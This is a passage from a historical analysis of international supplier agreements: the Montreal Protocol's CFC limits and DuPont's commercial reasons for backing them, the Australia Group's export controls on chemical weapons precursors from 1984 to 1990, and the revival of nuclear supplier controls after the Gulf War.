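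The second workshop, in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, was more useful. The American diplomat Richard Benedick chaired it and told delegates that they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. One researcher had modelled capacity and production ceilings alongside limits on sprays and foams, and found that neither approach would contain the build-up of chlorine. In another model, a spray ban added to a capacity ceiling lowered the expected ozone loss in 2100 from 4% to 3%. Delegates discussed the advantages of limiting total use over regulating one product after another. R. C. Knollys of the European aerosol federation agreed that controls on a single source of emissions would not work in the long run, as UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) notes. (His members filled the spray cans, so he had reason to prefer a wider target.)

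When formal talks resumed, European and American delegates still relied on different predictions of how fast ozone would disappear. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, feared that some would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. According to UNEP, he brought the leading modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, where they ran their models on nine scenarios for controlling CFCs, and he told the next session that they had reached a consensus.

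The final conference met in Montreal from 14 to 16 September 1987. The United States had sought a 95% cut by the end of the century and settled for 50%. The Community accepted real cuts instead of a high ceiling. The treaty controls production, as the Community had wanted, but it limits actual output rather than capacity. It also limits consumption, which covers the trade the Americans had complained about.

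### How the treaty counts

The Protocol sets two limits for each country. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the definitions:

- Production is what a country makes, minus what it destroys by an approved method.
- Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

Governments chose to count CFCs at the factory and the border because users were too scattered to monitor. They limited both production and consumption because a production limit alone would have let an importing country use as much as it could buy, and a consumption limit alone would have let an exporting country make as much as it could sell abroad.

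The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs apply to a country's total tonnage, weighted by each compound's ozone-depletion potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFCs 11, 12 and 114 count as 1.0, CFC-113 as 0.8 and CFC-115 as 0.6. Because only the total is limited, a country can cut back on one compound and keep another. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, form a separate group with weights of 3 to 10. Their limit was a freeze from 1992, with no cuts.

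Japan's figures show how this works. Its 1986 shipments, a fair stand-in for production, were 29,401 tonnes of CFC-11, 38,203 of CFC-12, 63,578 of CFC-113, 1,613 of CFC-114 and 130 of CFC-115:

29,401 + 38,203 + (63,578 × 0.8) + 1,613 + (130 × 0.6) ≈ 120,200 weighted tonnes

If Japan's imports and exports are ignored, its consumption is the same, and the treaty sets these limits:

| Year beginning | Consumption, % of 1986 | Production with the full extra allowance, % of 1986 | Japan's consumption (weighted tonnes) | Japan's production with the full extra allowance (weighted tonnes) |
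|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% | 110% | 120,200 | 132,200 |
| 1 July 1993 | 80% | 90% | 96,100 | 108,100 |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% | 65% | 60,100 | 78,100 |

The weighting gave Japan a good deal of freedom. Cleaning with CFC-113 accounted for about 49,700 of its weighted tonnes, so it could have kept all of that in 1998 and still had some 10,000 left for refrigerators and everything else. (The base figure is approximate. Japan later announced that it had produced about 73,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, some 8% more than the shipments suggest.)

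Producers could use the extra allowance only to supply the basic needs of developing countries that had joined the treaty, or for "industrial rationalization", which meant moving production from one member country to another. A company with two underused plants in different countries could close one and make everything in the other. Countries that had made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986 could trade production more freely, as long as their combined total stayed within the limits. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, complained that the allowance turned the 50% cut into a 35% cut. That would be true of production if every country used its full allowance.

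### Outsiders and latecomers

A CFC producer that stayed out of the treaty could expect less competition and higher prices. The treaty's trade rules were meant to remove that advantage, and they are a clear case of what Olson calls selective incentives.

From 1990 members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. Within three years of the treaty's entry into force, they were to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products too. In McDonald's view, the list would certainly have included refrigerators and air conditioners. Within five years they were to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing any, a restriction that might have covered televisions and computers. Members also had to discourage the export of CFC technology to non-members and stop giving new subsidies, credits or insurance for plants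 in those countries. A non-member could escape the import bans if a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the controls.

The treaty also restricted sales to non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export CFCs to non-members. Other members could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. Suppose Japan made 96,000 weighted tonnes in 1993 and exported 10,000. If the buyer had joined the treaty, Japan's consumption would be 86,000 tonnes and it could import another 10,000. If the buyer had not joined, Japan's consumption would count as 96,000 tonnes, almost exactly its limit, so it could not import enough to replace the exports and its own users would have less.

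Developing countries whose consumption was below 0.3 kilograms a head could delay each control by ten years, provided that they stayed below that level in the meantime. The parties also promised them help with substitutes, but did not specify how much or who would provide it, and a fund came only later. The ceiling was low for most countries, but for one with a billion people it came to 300,000 tonnes a year, as much as the United States had made in 1986.

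The treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. Assuming that the United States used about as much as it made, it could nearly have blocked the treaty by staying out, because almost every other large consumer would then have had to ratify. Once the treaty was in force, no single member had a veto over the cuts, whereas in the London nuclear group France alone could stop any change. The members could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote if the majority represented at least half of their total consumption, and the decision bound every member. Cancelling the 50% cut was harder, since it took two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of consumption.

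### A producers' bargain in an open conference

Fifty-five states and the European Community took part in the Montreal conference. Twenty-four of the states signed on 16 September, including Ghana, Panama, Senegal and Togo, and the Soviet Union signed in December. China took part and India sent only an observer. Neither had signed when the signature period closed a year later. The conference was too large and too open to be a supplier club in the sense that the seven in London were.

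The terms still reflected the interests of a few producers. One clause let a country add to its 1986 base the output of any plant it had begun or contracted for before the conference, if its national legislation already provided for the plant. The Los Angeles Times reported this as a concession to the Soviet Union. The easier transfer rules for small producers suited Canada, which had made 16,400 tonnes in 1984. Another clause let the Community's members meet their consumption limits jointly. According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), the drafting committee had a Canadian chair and members from Argentina, Australia, Britain, France, Japan and the United States. All of these countries made CFCs except Argentina, whose two producers had stopped in 1979. Drafting committees mostly settle wording, so the membership is only weak evidence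 of who held power. Countries without factories also had influence. The Nordic states had put CFC limits on the agenda, and developing countries, with Egypt speaking for them, had their ten-year delay and the trade rules protected in the record.

Other accounts credit science. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* calls Molina and Rowland's research and the discovery of the ozone hole the catalysts for an international response. Without them there would have been no treaty to negotiate. The hole probably explains why governments that had failed to agree in 1985 did agree in 1987, but it explains much less about the terms. Rowland thought a 95% cut was needed soon. UNEP deserves some credit for keeping the talks going after Vienna, and the Würzburg meeting removed one argument for delay. American diplomats pushed for deep cuts but got about half of what they had asked for. DuPont,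 which made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, had come to accept some international limits but still said there was no need for a treaty to impose cuts.

The Community's use of CFCs in spray cans helps explain the figure of 50%. Spray cans accounted for 53% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 it used in 1986, so it could make most or all of the cut by switching them to technology that other countries had used for years. A 95% cut would also have affected refrigeration and insulating foam, and DuPont expected to need another five to seven years to begin producing alternatives.

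## Why DuPont backed limits on CFCs and European producers resisted

In the mid-1970s the chemical company DuPont had more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Its large plants gave it lower costs than its rivals. But CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their low price, so producers built factories near their biggest markets. DuPont's main European competitors were Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany.

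### From denial to a cap

After Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, DuPont told Congress that it could safely wait two or three years for better evidence. The company helped pay for university research and warned that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop making the chemicals if credible evidence showed that they threatened health.

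DuPont's customers began moving away from CFCs before the federal ban. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans, and other consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned CFC propellants in 1978. Smith (1998), drawing on a Harvard Business School case study, puts DuPont's loss at a third of its CFC business. American producers now had far more capacity than orders and could not raise their prices. DuPont's after-tax profit on CFCs was 1.6% of sales between 1974 and 1979, and about 3% in the early 1980s.

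European firms could go on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that the American ban cost DuPont and other American makers 20% of the world market. Given the cost of shipping, the Europeans probably gained share by keeping their own customers, not by taking DuPont's. DuPont itself may not have lost much ground, since Smith gives it 27% of the world market in 1985. (That is a share of the market, and the earlier figure is a share of capacity, so the comparison is rough.)

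DuPont had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, estimates that it spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the decade. Smith gives a lower figure of $3–4 million a year, or at most $20 million over five years, and neither explains what the spending includes. In 1980 DuPont reported that several compounds could replace CFCs in some uses, and then stopped the work. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

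That same year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate CFCs beyond spray cans. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the plan, and argued that any further controls should be international. Forecasts of smaller ozone losses in the early 1980s and the Reagan administration's dislike of new regulation then reduced the pressure for new controls.

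The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived concern about CFCs. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began running atmospheric models that included the renewed growth in CFC production, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont concluded in an internal assessment that CFC production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

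DuPont waited for the Alliance to change its position, then in September 1986 publicly backed a treaty to limit emissions worldwide. It still saw "no immediate hazard" at current levels, but argued that science could not yet specify a safe rate of growth.

### What DuPont stood to gain

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, but it could afford to lose the business. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of the company's sales, and earned roughly $18 million after tax at a margin of 3%.

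The substitutes were forecast to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. They were harder to make and needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer firms could compete. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

DuPont could sell a fifth of the old volume at five times the old price and earn the same revenue. It later hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. Selling 40% of the old volume would double its revenue at five times the old price and quadruple it at ten times. Costs would rise too, so higher revenue would not necessarily mean higher profit, but DuPont expected better margins with fewer competitors.

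DuPont couldn't sell substitutes while CFCs remained cheap and plentiful, because nobody would pay five times as much for the same cooling. Nor could it create a shortage by closing its own plants, since its customers could have bought from Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, or from ICI. DuPont said in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation had provided an incentive to sell substitutes, and that with one it could introduce them in about five years. By 1993, by its own count, it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives, equal to about 28 years of after-tax earnings from its CFC business. That investment would have been hard to justify without an assured market.

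A cap on CFCs was enough to start the switch to substitutes, because manufacturers with growing sales would not keep relying on a chemical that might run short. The cap would also have supported the price of CFCs, as Olson's account of sellers who cut output predicts. But Smith reports that DuPont held its CFC prices down after the treaty, despite the shortage, to keep customers for the substitutes.

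Without a treaty, DuPont also risked faster cuts at home. In 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. The agency later pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30. If the United States acted alone, DuPont would lose its home market again while its foreign rivals kept selling cheap CFCs. A treaty would probably require slower cuts, and it would also bind ICI and Atochem. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on American officials ensuring that no clause gave the European producers an advantage.

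### Why ICI and Atochem held out

Maxwell and Briscoe think the European producers had the same long-term interest as DuPont. If so, their existing sales partly explain why they resisted. Spray cans were still a large part of their home market, and expensive new fluorocarbons were unlikely to sell well for that use. When European spray-can makers did switch, most chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. With deep cuts, ICI and Atochem would lose spray-can sales that their new products were unlikely to win back. DuPont had already lost its spray-can sales at home in the 1970s.

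The European producers also had less to fear if the talks failed. Without a treaty, DuPont would probably have faced harsh American rules. ICI and Atochem could have carried on much as before, because the Community's ceiling on capacity left them room to grow and the British and French governments were not threatening anything like the EPA's cuts.

In January 1987 the European producers' trade committee accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left some room for growth. The producers also suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Their suspicion was understandable but probably wrong. DuPont's main candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, still needed at least five more years of safety tests in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic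 to laboratory animals. Smith adds that until 1988 the share of sales DuPont spent on research in this business was less than half the share it spent across the company.

European firms had close access to their governments. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that the Americans once found an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem letterhead. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) says the firms wanted to preserve their market dominance and delay the cost of switching as long as possible. But he was their opponent in the talks, and the letterhead is better evidence of access than of motive. American firms had access too. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986) records five industry representatives in the American contingent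 at the Geneva talks in December 1986, alongside the European chemical and aerosol associations.

The Americans wanted trade restrictions in the treaty, but at that session the Community proposed only to study them and asked to postpone the next round from February to April. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

### Shared tests and a race for the market

After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, ICI and Atochem could no longer expect to continue as before, and the leading producers declared their support. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up two joint programmes. The Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) tested the toxicity of possible substitutes, and the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) studied their effects on the environment. Every firm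 needed the same data on the same few compounds, so each would have gained little by repeating a two-year animal test itself.

The firms mostly kept their manufacturing research to themselves, though a few worked in pairs, such as Atochem and Allied-Signal. DuPont had the largest programme and committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 the trade press did not expect anyone to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, several months before ICI's first plant was due to open.

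The race also changed what governments asked for. ICI moved quickly towards HFCs, which contain no chlorine, while DuPont and Atochem expanded their production of HCFCs as well. Falkner observes that in the early 1990s most European governments campaigned for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States and France defended them. The Americans and Europeans had nearly swapped roles since the mid-1980s. This shift is some of the better evidence for the commercial explanation, because governments changed their positions as their own firms' products changed.

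### Science, patents and technology

DuPont said it followed the science. When American senators urged it in February 1988 to keep its old promise and stop making CFCs, the company replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. In mid-March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were probably responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. In less than a week DuPont's managers decided to stop producing CFCs, and a company official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during that week. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC business, maintained that the company's position had always evolved with the best available science.

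The timing of DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs is hard to explain without the panel's report. But the report is not a full explanation, because other firms could read it too, and most CFC users went on defending the 50% cut. Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out only in December, after a commission of the West German parliament had called for a 95% reduction. DuPont could move quickly because it had committed to substitutes in 1986. Its managers also knew that the report would bring earlier deadlines, and its head of external affairs warned that a rival might announce a phase-out first and take the credit.

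What DuPont said about the science also changed with its business. In the 1970s it stressed the uncertainty and asked for delay. By 1991, when it had substitutes to sell, its executives were urging the EPA to move faster. *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the company had brought its own end date for CFCs forward to 1996. New findings that year showed ozone disappearing faster than expected, so DuPont had scientific as well as commercial reasons to speed up the phase-out.

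The dates count against another explanation, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. Smith's chronology has the CFC patents expiring in the 1940s, some forty years before DuPont changed its position, and company officials denied that patents had any influence. The loss of patent protection may still have mattered less directly, because it had made CFCs a commodity that any large chemical firm could produce, while DuPont could sell the substitutes as proprietary products.

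Falkner, who is mainly concerned with what happened after 1987, argues that firms had power because they controlled the technology. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on the producers to tell them how fast they could cut CFCs. When DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out in March 1988, governments could discuss a target that industry had called impossible. Similarly, the West German company Hoechst, which got only 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs, promised in April 1989 to stop making them by 1995. The West German government then pressed the whole European Community to adopt that date.

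The producers' power depended on how much their customers needed them. Electronics firms that used the solvent CFC-113 for cleaning switched to other methods or found ways to skip the cleaning, without waiting for a substitute. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

Falkner also objects to purely economic explanations, because the producers had fought regulation for more than ten years and accepted the treaty only as a second-best solution. This is a fair objection to claims that DuPont wanted the controls all along. But a company that would rather have no rules can still prefer a treaty to strict rules at home, and that was roughly DuPont's position in 1986.

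### When a dominant producer gains from limits

A dominant producer is most likely to gain from limits on its own product when the product earns little and the firm is better placed than its rivals to make a replacement. Its customers must need that replacement and be able to pay for it, which was true of refrigerator makers but not of electronics firms. The limits must also bind competitors and take effect slowly enough for the firm to test new products and build plants. The prospect of harsher rules at home makes such limits more attractive, and this is where DuPont's position differed most sharply from that of ICI and Atochem.

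Even then, DuPont's gain is uncertain. Congress taxed some of the extra profit that DuPont might have made from scarce CFCs, and in 1990 adopted limits on HCFCs, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one.

Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists one of "the green and the greedy", and think regulators should look for other industries in which some firms would profit from a new rule. They doubt climate policy would offer conditions as favourable, because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries. The nuclear exporters of the 1970s had no comparable way to profit from restraint. When France gave up its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, it had no substitute to sell that would earn it more.

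## The Australia Group and chemical weapons precursors, 1984–1990

In March 1984 the United Nations Secretary-General sent four specialists to Iran, which had been complaining since November that Iraq was using chemical weapons against it. They took liquid from an unexploded bomb near the front, and laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified it as mustard gas. A second liquid, which Iranian forces had collected after another attack, matched tabun, a nerve agent, but this evidence was somewhat weaker because the specialists could not examine the bomb it came from. Their findings are in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984).

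The specialists' task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran, and what kind. It did not include naming the attacker or tracing the materials. A later mission concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions", according to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*.

Governments also learned that Iraq had bought much of what it needed from ordinary chemical companies. Brockmann says the UN investigation discovered this, but the Australia Group's *Background Paper* presents it as separate evidence and does not say who found it. At least some of the purchases were legal, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

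Thiodiglycol shows why such purchases were hard to spot. It is a precursor of mustard gas, but the textile industry also used large amounts of it at the time, according to *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, an article from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA. An exporter could not tell from the chemical alone whether an order was going to a textile mill or a weapons plant. The clues were the buyer, the quantity and the destination.

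### Gaps between national controls

In April 1984 several governments began to require licences for exports of certain precursors. Each chose its own chemicals and applied its own rules, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), an anniversary booklet from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls.

Those differences between lists can matter more than how long the lists are, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a weapons programme wants ten chemicals, and ten governments each control nine of them but each leaves out a different one. The buyer can get all ten without a licence by ordering each one from the country that doesn't control it. If all ten governments instead controlled the same eight chemicals, the buyer could get only two without a licence.

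Even with a common list, though, one government could still approve an order that another had refused.

### Brussels, June 1985

In April 1985 Australia proposed that the countries with export licensing meet to harmonise their controls. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June to discuss how to stop Iraq from getting materials for chemical weapons through otherwise legitimate trade, and all of them agreed to continue.

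The group's secretariat gives the year each member joined in the WTO's *Australia Group*, a chapter it wrote for a guide to export regulations. It dates seventeen states to 1985:

- Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States
- Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany
- Portugal and Spain

The same chapter says that Australia and fourteen other countries founded the group. Portugal and Spain probably account for the difference, because without them the list has fifteen states, including all ten members of the European Community at the time. Portugal and Spain entered the Community in January 1986 and may have joined the group at its second meeting, in September 1985.

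Each of the fifteen founders had already introduced export controls of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. Australia wanted to repair existing controls by harmonising them, and a country without any would have had nothing to harmonise. The founders were not simply the largest producers. Luxembourg and New Zealand were hardly major chemical exporters, while Switzerland, which had some of the world's best-known chemical companies, joined only in 1987.

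Every government at the Brussels meeting had already decided to restrict its own exporters. This made the group much easier to start than the London nuclear club, where the United States had to win France over with concessions. But the countries with no controls, where a frustrated buyer would try next, were not there.

Australia was also an unusual leader for a supplier club because it was neither a superpower nor one of the main chemical producers. Bob Mathews, a scientist in its defence research organisation, drew up the first list of precursors in 1985, according to the historian David Lee in an article for the group's fortieth anniversary. Australia has chaired the group ever since and runs its secretariat, and Brockmann notes that it alone bears the cost.

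### How the group works

The Australia Group has no treaty or charter, and its members take on no legal obligations. They agree on lists of items by consensus, and each government then requires licences for those items under its own law. A government can also control more than the group has agreed.

Members share what they know about weapons programmes and the people buying for them. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, they tell one another about suspicious enquiries and refused licences, and give companies guidelines for recognising doubtful orders. Companies are often the first to see an order, and one government may have intelligence about a buyer that another lacks.

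In May 1989, almost four years after the Brussels meeting, the group adopted an American proposal that members notify one another when they denied an export licence, according to a Federation of American Scientists table of the group's decisions. Until then, a government that refused a sale apparently had no agreed duty to tell the others, the same gap as in the London guidelines. Even with these notices, a buyer could split a large order among several countries so that no single purchase looked suspicious. In June 1990 the United States proposed that members also share information on approved licences, which would have helped officials detect split orders.

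The group also avoided publicity, and did not issue a press release until May 1991. Its low profile probably made it easier for governments to share intelligence, but a chemical company in a country outside the group would have found it hard to follow rules the group had not announced.

### A short list and a long one

The members kept two lists of chemicals. Those on the core list, which began with five, needed an export licence in every member country. For the longer warning list, governments told their chemical industries which products to watch and asked them to report suspicious transactions. The table below uses the Federation of American Scientists' record. The core figure of nine for December 1988 and May 1989 is calculated from the previous total of eight plus the one chemical that members added in December 1988.

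| Meeting | Core list | Warning list |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | 5 | none yet |
| May 1986 | 5 | 35 |
| September 1987 | 8 | not given |
| December 1988 | 9 | 44 |
| May 1989 | 9 | 50 |
| June 1990 | 10 | 50 |
| December 1990 | 13 | 50 |

The core list grew by only eight chemicals in five and a half years, while the warning list, which was much less of a burden on governments and companies, had 35 within a year of the first meeting. The core chemicals appear to have been a subset of the warning list, because the record identifies later additions to the core by number and the members agreed in May 1991 to control all 50. If so, at the end of 1990 the members still had no common licence requirement for 37 chemicals they had told their own companies to watch.

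Members could control more chemicals than those on the core list. Japan imposed controls on all 50 chemicals in 1989, when the core list had nine. This helped keep precursors from weapons programmes, but it also recreated some of the differences in export controls that had led members to form the group. A buyer who needed a Japanese licence for one of the other 41 chemicals might not need one elsewhere in the group.

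The core list may have grown slowly partly because decisions required consensus, so any member could keep a chemical off it. The licensing burden may also have slowed it, since each addition meant more applications for companies and officials to handle, nearly all of them for harmless sales. The warning list avoided that paperwork by relying on firms to report suspicious orders, even though they might lose the sale by doing so. A careless or dishonest company could therefore let a suspicious order go unreported.

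### What the chemical companies did

Some companies made sales that the controls were meant to prevent. In the late 1980s it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, in what is also called the Imhausen affair, after a West German chemical company. Iraq had bought at least some of its precursors legally before governments imposed controls, but Libya's suppliers were working after the main Western governments had begun to coordinate their controls.

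Rabta also exposed a weakness in the lists, which covered chemicals but not the equipment for a plant. The members had discussed a warning list for equipment in April 1988 and adopted one in December 1989. Between those dates, they added one chemical to the core list and ten to the warning list, and agreed to notify one another of refusals. Brockmann says that exposing the affair led to significantly stronger controls, and the timing fits. But the equipment list was only a warning to industry, and licensing came later.

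The chemical industry as a whole had reasons to support controls. The Australia Group says that chemical companies firmly backed the principle that they should not supply weapons programmes by accident. This is the group's own account, and a company was unlikely to oppose the principle in public, but the industry's commercial interests make the claim plausible. The controls affected sales to only a few countries, and licensing could keep a company from being named in a report on gas attacks. If rivals in other countries needed the same licence, an honest company was also less likely to lose the order to one of them.

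The chemical companies' position was therefore between that of the nuclear exporters and that of DuPont. Unlike DuPont, they had no profitable substitute ready, but they had much less to lose than a firm selling a reactor or reprocessing plant. A refused shipment of a commodity chemical was probably a small part of a large company's business, but it could matter a great deal to a small trading firm that specialised in difficult customers.

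Governments also brought industry into the negotiations for a convention banning chemical weapons. In 1989 the talks were stuck, partly over how to separate weapons-relevant chemicals from those in ordinary industrial use. That year Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, chaired a conference with representatives of 66 countries and the leading chemical industries. Lee presents it as an effort to break the deadlock. Companies' cooperation mattered more for the treaty than for export licences, because inspectors would have to enter their factories.

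### Production outside the group

Of the three early clubs, the Australia Group had the weakest claim to control supply. Only a few countries could sell a reprocessing plant in 1975, and the European Community and the United States made 72% of the world's CFCs in 1986, but many precursors were commodities that an ordinary chemical industry could make. The Australia Group's paper gives no figure for its members' share of production, so nobody can calculate from it how much a determined buyer could have bought from non-members.

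The members seem to have worried about supply from outside the group. From early 1986, individual members held talks to encourage other relevant countries to introduce similar controls. In December 1989 the United States proposed harmonising controls with "emerging suppliers", and a year later the group held a seminar for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. By then the group had twenty member states, including Norway, Switzerland and Austria, but not the Soviet Union, China, India or Brazil.

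In 1988 the United Nations Security Council called on all states to apply strict controls to exports of such chemicals to Iran and Iraq, or to establish them if they had none. The call applied to many states outside the group, but each government still had to pass and enforce its own rules.

Buyers could also order through traders in countries that made no precursors, so the group wanted controls in transit countries as well as in producing ones.

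Still, the two best-known failures aren't evidence that outside production defeated the club, because Iraq bought from Western companies before controls were in place and Libya used Western suppliers even after the group existed. Western firms may have offered better goods, or the technical help needed to build a plant. If so, members had more power over weapons programmes than their share of commodity production suggests. But investigators may also have found the Western suppliers because those were the ones they could investigate, and missed purchases made elsewhere.

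### Stopped, delayed or diverted

The Australia Group makes fairly modest claims for its controls. In its paper, the group acknowledges that their effect "cannot be established in an absolute manner", but maintains that they cut off some sources of supply, diverted delivery routes and made chemical weapons more expensive to acquire. It adds that some countries had to use less efficient production methods, and that the cost may have led others not to pursue the weapons at all. The paper names none of these countries, so outsiders can't check the claims. The last claim would be especially hard to prove, since a government that quietly decides against chemical weapons leaves little evidence of why.

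The war provides no sign that the controls succeeded quickly. The 1986 mission that named Iraqi forces as the users also found that the attacks were continuing more intensely than before, and another mission found in April 1988 that chemical weapons had again been used in both countries. But the attacks are poor evidence of how much Iraq could still import, because export licences could not recover chemicals it had already received or equipment it had already installed.

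A fairer test would compare what Iraq tried to buy after 1985 with what it received, how long it waited and what it paid, but the group's public accounts do not include those figures. If one trusts the members' judgment of their own work, the accounts suggest that the group raised costs and lengthened supply routes. They do not show that it stopped a determined state from getting precursors. The members concluded that export licensing could not be a complete barrier in the longer term.

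## How the nuclear and chemical clubs were rebuilt after Iraq and whom they admitted

While the London nuclear group was not meeting, from September 1977 to March 1991, Pakistan built up a uranium enrichment programme, mostly with parts that the group's rules did not cover. A. Q. Khan, who organised the programme, had supplied Pakistan with centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO in 1974. Stewart recounts that Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the programme and then bought from URENCO's own suppliers. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate its isotopes. Its motor needs an inverter, which supplies current at a chosen frequency and so sets the motor's speed. Lifts and many other machines contain inverters, but only some types reach the high frequencies centrifuges need.

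Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, and its officials inferred that Pakistan had chosen to enrich uranium with centrifuges. They could require licences for British exports, ask a few other governments to do the same, or seek a general rule on dual-use items, and two years later they were still deciding. In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade doubted that export controls would work and worried about their effect on ordinary trade. He agreed to them only because he saw no other practical way to stop a particular export, and he thought it essential to persuade other possible suppliers to follow Britain's example.

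British officials sorted those suppliers into three groups:

- The United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland were thought to make suitable inverters, and Britain approached them.
- Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy might make them, and Britain approached these countries too.
- Spain, India, the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China, South Korea, Iran, Israel, South Africa, Brazil and Pakistan itself could make them if they wished. Britain approached none of them.

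Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, so the appeals came too late to keep it from starting, but they could still have slowed it.

Stewart thinks the suppliers' group would probably have coordinated controls on such items if it had kept meeting, but his own evidence gives some reason to doubt this. The group was still meeting when Britain first heard about the inverters, and it never seriously discussed dual-use items. In 1978 Britain also had reasons to avoid the group that regular meetings would not have removed. Nine of the eleven governments Britain approached were members, but so was the Soviet Union, and British officials feared that Moscow would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer. France also preferred informal approaches.

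In 1981 Britain took a proposal for common controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. That committee had more members, and its link to the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it harder to criticize as a club of nuclear haves. But its mandate did not extend beyond specially designed equipment, so it could do little about goods that also had ordinary uses. Some governments controlled these dual-use goods on their own during the 1980s, and coverage varied widely.

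### From The Hague to Warsaw

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Much of Iraq's effort had gone into buying dual-use items that the London guidelines did not cover, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Iraq used these items to make controlled equipment at home.

Pressure for reform began before Iraq's nuclear program was discovered. In 1990 a committee of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference urged suppliers to coordinate their controls on items outside the treaty's definition and to require full-scope safeguards from their customers. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group's talks on dual-use items, later rejected the idea that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, but he gave the Gulf War much of the credit for how quickly governments then agreed.

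The Netherlands hosted the first meeting in The Hague in March 1991. The governments called it informal, partly to placate Moscow, whose representative at the IAEA had argued that a revived group should include large customers such as India. When Britain checked with Moscow, it found that the Soviet government held a milder view, regretting the absence of emerging suppliers but welcoming the resumption of meetings. A working group on dual-use items then met four times, and the members adopted its proposals in Warsaw in April 1992.

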